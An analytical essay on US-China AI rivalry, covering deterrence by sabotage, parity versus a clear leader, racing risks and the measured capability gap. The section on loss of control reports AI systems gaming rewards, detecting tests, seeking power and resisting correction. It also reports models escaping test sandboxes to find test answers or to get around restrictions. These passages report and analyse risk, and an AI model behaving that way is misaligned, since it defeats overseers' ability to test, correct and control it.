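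Hendrycks suggests setting the threshold at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. Abecassis objects that this is about the last moment anyone could act, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. Abecassis would rather set limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating compute, which are easier to monitor. This would delay some of the benefits of AI and would stop the competition rather than balance it.

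Hendrycks and Khoja say that, under most forecasts, rivals would have months or years to respond to automated AI research. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague thresholds. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and no one has taken down its power grid. The example supports their point, but it applies less well to AI research, because a blackout is unmistakable, while research may become automated so gradually that no one can say when it happened.

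The critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. If an attacker corrupts a training run, developers can restore an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, which are hard to hide underground because they produce so much heat, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting both would take so much time and money that the leader might lose its lead anyway.

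A delay might be enough to preserve rough parity. If China is seven months behind, an attack that sets American developers back seven months could bring the two countries level. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, says that even stealing a rival's model can count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. The United States could also sabotage China. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the two countries often secretly sabotage each other, and both continue developing AI, but more slowly. He calls this dynamic stable, but admits that the sample is small and that he has not seen sabotage halt AI development.

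Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on and hope to get away with it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that by refusing to negotiate it would confirm its hostile intentions and could face worse. This means the threat has to include something worse than the loss of the project. Abecassis had already warned that MAIM would end up relying on threats against targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

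Escalation is the most serious of these problems. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore do nothing, preferring to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Mazarr adds that the Cold War stayed stable because each superpower could always strike back, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

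Hendrycks and Khoja find the comparison with nuclear deterrence unhelpful and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China, Russia and the United States all have them. The Iranian case therefore can't show that a nuclear power would accept the destruction of its most valuable technology without hitting back.

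Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives the plan about a 25 per cent chance of working. The figures are guesses, but they show how a plan can seem plausible at every step and still be more likely to fail than to work. For a plan meant to keep the peace, they also imply an alarming 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4).

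### Hardening and the speed of progress

Mazarr's alternative is almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its own so that an attack wouldn't succeed. Each would also keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly aims to discourage conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, fear that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic.

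The disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and expects its discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing. A country a few months behind would then have time to adapt, and rough parity could last without threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. In that case, rough parity at the start would protect no one, and the trailing state would have to stop the leader or submit.

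Mazarr's approach seems safer if progress is gradual, since it doesn't require anyone to attack a nuclear power. But if progress is fast, protecting data centres so well that no one can destroy them would reassure Washington but also take away Beijing's last means of stopping an American bid for dominance. Mazarr accepts that governments will act on what they believe about the speed of AI progress, even if they are wrong.

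### Parity that both sides recognise

Parity can make rivals cautious only if they know about it. Evenly matched rivals can settle a dispute if they agree on the odds, but may fight if each believes it is ahead. Part of Waltz's case for two great powers was that they would be less likely to miscalculate. He argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows. But with AI, a state may struggle to judge the strength of even one rival.

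Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting" and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

Governments have little reason to correct these mistakes. Arnold points out that a state close to a breakthrough would want to seem further behind to avoid sabotage. In a crisis, it might want to seem further ahead to make its rival back down. Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI makes miscalculation more likely. Faster progress would shorten that period, but it could also end the parity.

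Trump describes today's gap as an American lead, while African Futures and Innovation describes it as parity. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. American officials could therefore look at the models and conclude that the United States is winning, while Chinese officials look at factories and conclude that China is. This may be harmless in quiet times, and even helpful, since neither government feels desperate. In a crisis over Taiwan, however, each could expect the other to back down.

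## The case that the race raises risk whoever leads

The arguments for a clear leader and for rough parity are both about how much power each state should have. Other writers think the competition itself is the main hazard. If they are right, the race could put the world at terrible risk even if it ended in an ideal distribution of power.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a state racing to superintelligence takes three risks. A rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and the AI may escape human control.

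### What a racing state risks

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the one that started it. Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that the United States would win, and they doubt that China is racing yet. American talk of an all-or-nothing contest could help create the rival the United States fears by persuading Beijing that it has to compete.

The danger of war comes mostly from fear that the balance of power is about to shift, though a race would also push armed forces to automate more of their decisions. Rendall and colleagues are fairly sceptical that preventive war is likely. Without concrete evidence of superintelligence, officials will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The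 United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and leaders might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

States faced both of these dangers in earlier arms races. Loss of control is new because an AI system, unlike a missile, could have aims of its own. Winning the race would also do less to remove this danger than the other two.

### Why a state might build an AI it can't control

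Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right over a huge number of attempts, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The system may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Developers can see what a system does in training but not why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. Some frontier models can now often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, which makes the tests less informative.

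An AI system could endanger people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal could have reason to gather power and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or talk people out of switching it off.

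Nobody has built such a system, and experts disagree about how likely this outcome is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

Less serious failures have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one, with some safeguards lowered and no direct access to the internet. The models broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to look for material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?") (钟言 [Zhong Yan], 2026), a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, compares the models to an exam candidate who runs out of the hall to search the teacher's office for the answers.

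A month later Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The two incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one country's models, though they don't show that international rivalry causes such failures.

A government could know all this and still go ahead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider those outcomes equally bad for their state, they will accept the 10 per cent risk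 and build it.

Whether the United States should hold back depends on two judgements that a government could easily get wrong. If the chance of China going ahead were only 5 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back. It might also hold back if its leaders thought human extinction was much worse than foreign domination. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view when considering the danger that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said that even Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind.

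### Why a national lead would not remove the danger

Aschenbrenner answered that a leading country could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the leader would want to. In September 2026, Trump compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress because the country was leading China "by a lot". He treated caution as a threat to the lead rather than something the lead made possible.

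A national lead wouldn't end the rivalry among American companies, which already seems to affect safety. In Perry World House and RAND's 2025 collection, Miles Brundage points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test them. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change.

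Even a cautious leader might stop its safety work too early. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success with weaker systems would make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence. A lead could still be valuable if the control problem is difficult but solvable, since an extra year of research might make the difference. But a system nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it.

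### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman wrote their paper after a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. They accept the assumptions behind the argument for racing and try to show that those assumptions make racing a mistake. They don't try to settle how soon superintelligence might arrive or how hard it would be to control.

They identify two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, since otherwise there would be little to win. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival, since otherwise the United States would have no rival to beat.

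Suppose both assumptions are true. Chinese leaders would see that a successful American project would leave them defenceless, so they would have a strong reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if one of these things were true:

- China didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing.
- China didn't know how far the American project had got, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would be very hard to hide.
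- China expected to win, but that would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears. Better security can prevent the theft, but it makes an attack more tempting for China. This complicates the safety case for a clear leader, because a wider gap gives the leader more time to be careful but also gives its rival more reason to strike.

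The same assumptions imply that AI would be harder to control. To give one state a decisive advantage, AI would probably have to improve so suddenly that no rival could respond in time. Safety researchers would also have little time to respond, and methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on a much more powerful one. Katzke and Futerman add that even a successful project could concentrate so much power within the United States that the country lost the democracy it had set out to defend.

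Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustrative scoring, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

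That threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If the lone racer gets 9 points instead of 2, each state needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will hold back. If it gets more than 10, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides follow their own interests and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The case for restraint therefore depends on leaders believing that even a winner would probably regret the race.

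### Whether the assumptions are true

There are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. James Fearon, in Perry World House and RAND's collection, argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that truly runaway growth in AI capabilities is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

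Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could probably keep up if progress is gradual. The trap they describe would then be less dangerous, but there would also be less to gain from racing. The risk of losing control of an AI would be lower but wouldn't disappear, since an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to defeat a nuclear power.

It is also doubtful that governments understand what is at stake. Trump's order renaming AI gave regulators 60 days to define "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), so the government adopted the term before defining it. China's foreign ministry responded that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). We can infer little from either statement about what the two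 governments expect.

The most serious weakness in Katzke and Futerman's argument is that a leader can want the prize and still not believe the race is dangerous. Trump, for example, wants to win but dismisses warnings of catastrophe. To such a leader, the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma and holding back looks foolish. The argument shows that well-informed governments should stop, but not that real ones will. Partial understanding may be the worst case, because one government could be frightened enough to attack while the other isn't worried enough to slow down.

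### The fear of handing over the lead

Critics of restraint say that if one country slows down, its rival will take the lead. Trump made a version of this argument when he refused to combine American and Chinese efforts, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

This is a strong objection to a country stopping alone, but neither paper mainly proposes that. Katzke and Futerman want both sides to hold back, with ways to check that they are doing so. Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to do more safety research and share the results. It did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet weapon could have killed Americans. Likewise, no country gains if its rival loses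 control of a superintelligence. But some safety methods might also help a rival build more useful AI, so sharing them might have a downside.

Even proposals for a joint slowdown meet suspicion in Washington and Beijing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and, where possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Only four months earlier, Anthropic had been arguing for a lead of one to two years over China. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal and calls the sudden enthusiasm for it irrational. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic, while Trump saw such calls as an attempt to hold America back.

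### Kreps's case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps's objection goes further, because she worries about a long, ambiguous period before AGI and therefore concludes that a faster race could be safer. In her chapter for Perry World House and RAND, she compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She sees it mainly as a prediction tool that could show leaders how a blockade might escalate or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. Governments and companies could run separate systems but agree on common ways of testing them. If rivals' forecasts became more alike, the rivals would be less likely to go to war by mistake.

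Her historical example doesn't support her conclusion very well. All of those crises came after the atomic bomb was built. If AGI followed the same pattern, reaching it sooner would start the dangerous years earlier rather than shorten them.

Kreps also assumes that governments will be able to judge roughly how far their rivals have got from published tests and the amount of compute those rivals use. She admits that an open state could suffer if its rival kept secrets. Racing makes openness less likely because each side has more to hide. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Many experts now expect it much sooner. If they are right, the ambiguous period will be shorter anyway, so acceleration would remove less of it, and governments will have less time to agree on common tests.

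In the chapter, Kreps discusses false outputs from AI but says almost nothing about an AI with goals of its own. For anyone mainly worried about loss of control, reaching AGI sooner has a serious drawback because it leaves safety researchers less time to do their work. Kreps makes a good case for greater openness between rivals, but the case for speed is much weaker.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

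American leaders can justify racing more easily if China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues think it probably isn't. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

China's official plans give some support to this view. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for China to "explore pathways" towards AGI, but its executive summary doesn't mention AGI, as Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The government's AI agenda for 2026 puts more weight on concrete targets for using AI, and officials hope that robots will make up for a shrinking workforce. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but hasn't made it its organising goal.

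China's AI spending is harder to interpret. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found in *Wuhan's AI Development* that large models still take a significant share of the country's AI investment, while leading state-funded institutes are also exploring AGI through AI that acts in the physical world. Local governments have paid for camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. These projects could be a slower route to AGI, a way to improve factories, or both. Qian suggests that a shortage of compute also draws Chinese researchers to theories of AGI in which compute matters less. If so, China's apparent restraint may partly reflect a lack of chips, and could change if it had more of them.

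Chinese officials have written about the risk of losing control of AI for several years. The Straits Times reports that a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in 2024 raised the possibility that future AI could copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

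In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), published in *Qiushi* in November 2026, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

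Sheehan's comment is about the strength of the language and isn't evidence of a change in policy. jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also blames unilateral export controls for damaging trust between the major powers. But it was probably deliberate, since the editors repeated it in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?").

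*Qiushi* didn't call for a slowdown. Another extract, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System", 2026), recommends safety limits that nobody may cross and room for companies to innovate. It proposes that countries cooperate first on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. Zhong Yan had been more explicit in July, insisting that refusing to develop AI was never the answer to the risk.

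Chinese companies' work is less reassuring than the official plans. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as a purely commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that an AI system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian thinks MiniMax and the institute are both attempting what American researchers would recognise as AI improving itself, though neither described its work as a step towards an intelligence explosion.

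The public evidence therefore points to strong competition in AI without a national sprint for superintelligence. An American leader who assumes that such a sprint is under way could help start one. But Chinese developers could also automate AI research for ordinary commercial reasons and build dangerous systems without Beijing ever deciding to race.

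## Whether an AI lead can be clear and lasting

The argument that a clear AI leader would make the world safer depends on a lead that is large, lasting and obvious to rivals. The United States probably doesn't have such a lead yet. Most estimates from 2026 put its best models between four and nine months ahead of China's, and nobody knows how far ahead its unreleased models are.

### How large the lead is

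One way to measure the gap is by how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In late 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. Separately, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the 9-point gap amounts to nearly eight months of progress.

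In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated, was eight months behind the leading US models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. At hacking, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind.

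The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic's top model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, however, the United States had never lost the lead.

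Other estimates of the gap change quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. One or two new models can cut the gap in a ranking by a third in a month, but national power doesn't change that fast.

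A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the test was. CAISI's method accounts for difficulty by giving every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score. It assumes that the odds of success depend only on the difference between the two. A 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better on any task.

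The same difference in ability can produce a large gap in scores on a hard test and a small one on an easy test. If DeepSeek V4 solves half the tasks in a hard test, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent. In an easy test where DeepSeek V4 solves 97 per cent, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.8 per cent, less than three percentage points more. CAISI's actual results follow this pattern. DeepSeek V4 was 3 points behind on one set of school mathematics problems but 34 points behind on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

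The choice of tests matters as well. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was level with American models only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it included some that aren't public, so developers couldn't have trained their models on them. This makes its estimate more convincing, although CAISI isn't a neutral body. Its current list of duties, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. (The new name follows Trump's order on terminology.)

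The UK's AI Security Institute got broadly similar results. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 were about as good at hacking as leading models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the equivalent gap had been six to ten months.

American developers also overstate their models' scores. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own figures were about 5 percentage points too high, and that the overstatement did not differ significantly between the two countries. Its estimate of the AI gap between the countries ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the method.

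The estimates in months deserve more weight than the percentages, especially when they come from tests that developers haven't seen. They show a real American lead, but one well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

### Why rivals can't be sure who is ahead

Two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which tests they use. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its own results showed the model beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). British and American testers then examined its hacking skills. They found it was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) they had seen, but that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

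A month later, Z.ai said its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Someone relying on companies' announcements would have thought that China had caught up in cybersecurity, where official testers had just found it far behind.

Developers also keep some models private, which makes the gap between US and Chinese AI harder to measure. One forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The Chinese model scored slightly higher on a public index, which suggests a gap of under two months. But Anthropic was already running the much stronger Mythos internally in February. Counting that model, the commenter puts the gap at about six months, though this is one person's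 rough guess. Anthropic says Chinese labs also increasingly keep their best models private.

Military systems are harder still to compare because their strength depends on secret data, software and training as well as the model. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that in February 2026 American planners used a targeting system that combined Claude with Palantir software to select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Iran and China could not have used public tests of Claude to judge how well that combination would work.

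An AI lead may be hard to keep both clear and lasting, which is a problem for the argument that a clear leader would make the world safer. A developer that releases a model shows rivals how good it is, but also gives them a chance to copy it. Keeping the model secret protects the lead but also hides it. The most lasting lead may therefore be one that rivals don't recognise, and so it can't discourage them from a challenge.

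### How compute widens the gap

Compute is the best reason to expect the American lead to grow. Developers need chips to train models, serve customers and test new ideas. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Those figures are forecasts, not counts of finished chips, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls they support. They also don't mean Huawei's output will fall. If Huawei's output grew by 50 per cent while Nvidia's tripled, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's would halve.

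The United States has a smaller lead over China in existing computing power than in new chip production, because many of China's computers contain American chips. By Segal's figures, the lead in existing computing power is five to one, compared with 25 to one for Nvidia's new production over Huawei's in 2026. Anthropic cites another estimate that stricter controls could give the United States 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

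A fivefold advantage in chips has so far coincided with a lead of months. One reason is that each further improvement in a model tends to need several times more compute, so even a big advantage in chips leads to a modest advantage in performance. Chinese developers have also been good at compensating for having fewer chips.

China can't easily fix the shortage by making its own chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands to block their sale to China. Chinese chipmakers can partly make up for this with older machines, but at higher cost and with less reliable results. According to Späth, former ASML engineers have built a copy of the advanced machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, but in June 2026 it was unclear whether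 it fully worked. China also struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

The American advantage has weak points. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes an estimated 92 per cent of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, so even a lead in compute that had lasted for years could disappear quickly in a war over the island. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which the electronics industry needs. Späth argues that Beijing's hold over these minerals is more secure than Washington's hold over ASML, which depends on Dutch cooperation.

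### How rivals catch up

Chinese companies have reduced their chip shortage by smuggling. Anthropic reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips they can't buy. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

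Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do this with their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies doing it with American models against the owners' rules. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

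Distillation has limits. The Decoder suggests it may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking despite strong general results. That would make sense if safeguards stop American models from demonstrating advanced attacks, since a student model can't learn from answers the teacher model doesn't give. Distillation also requires a fair amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would make it harder.

Theft could transfer much more, because anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would immediately have the whole model, perhaps before its developer had released it. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that security at AI labs is lax, and a single successful theft could erase a lead that had cost billions of dollars to build.

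Efficiency helps the trailing side as well. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that Z.ai's skill is the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match leading public American ones. Anthropic argues, however, that efficiency is no substitute for compute, because researchers need a lot of compute to discover better methods. The leader can also use any method that its rivals publish.

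Open-weight models spread these advances further. Späth argues that leading companies widen the gap by spending heavily on a new capability, and open models then close it, now within three to six months. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that with each generation, open models took half as long to catch up with the first closed model of the era.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months that year. At 14 points of progress a year on its index, four months should be worth about 5 points, but the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap was probably larger because progress comes in jumps. When a company releases a much better model, the gap in ability grows immediately but the delay in months does not, so a short delay can hide a large temporary advantage.

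### Export controls in late 2026

By late 2026, the United States was restricting sales of its best AI chips to China and working with allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Renting chips abroad had been the obvious gap in these controls. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. That month, lawmakers proposed another bill, the MATCH Act, which would require allies to follow American controls on chipmaking.

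The Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) described new limits on access to overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic were also blocking distillation more aggressively. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted three sources of help for Chinese AI firms that were targeted in the same month: smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models.

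The first effects appeared within weeks. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was among the models facing delays. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

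An average gap of nine months is plausible. A company's latest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Moving from the faster schedule to the slower one would therefore add about three months to the average gap, even if each new model came as close to the leading one as before.

These are still predictions, and Chinese companies might find other suppliers. Huawei will also gain customers who have no alternative. Since late 2025, China has required chipmakers adding capacity to use Chinese equipment for at least half of it. The controls may widen the gap for a few years but help create a Chinese industry that later closes it. Anthropic sees little evidence of this so far and points out that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began.

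Even if the prediction of nine months is right, the gap would be within the range that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

### Whether use matters more than first place

All these measurements are based on the assumption that the country with the best model gains the most. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. He argues that they shift power towards the country that spreads them most widely, which may not be the country that invents them or dominates the newest industry.

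In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead as an economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. The United States had fewer great scientists than Germany but trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan did so well in electronics that many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

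If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in models would matter much less than how many companies, offices and military units can use them well. The gains would also take decades, which would give rivals time to adapt and make a sudden shift in power unlikely.

It is less obvious which country this favours. Späth describes a Xiaomi factory that makes a smartphone every second with almost no human labour, and a BYD car plant that is about 97 per cent automated. But these two showpieces are weak evidence of how well the average Chinese company uses AI. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than its research record suggests.

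American forces offer some evidence for Ding's view. Späth reports that in tests, 20 people using the Pentagon's targeting system worked as fast as the 2,000-person team of the 2003 Iraq war. To reach that speed, the Pentagon had to connect the AI model to its data and teach people to use it. A rival that bought the same model would have to do the same work.

Späth only partly agrees with Ding, despite subtitling the paper "The Race That Isn't One". Späth thinks that having the best models, the most compute and the best researchers matters in the contest between the United States and China, which Späth calls "first-past-the-post". But Späth thinks other countries can get AI that is good enough for most purposes by adapting open models, and should worry about which foreign suppliers they depend on.

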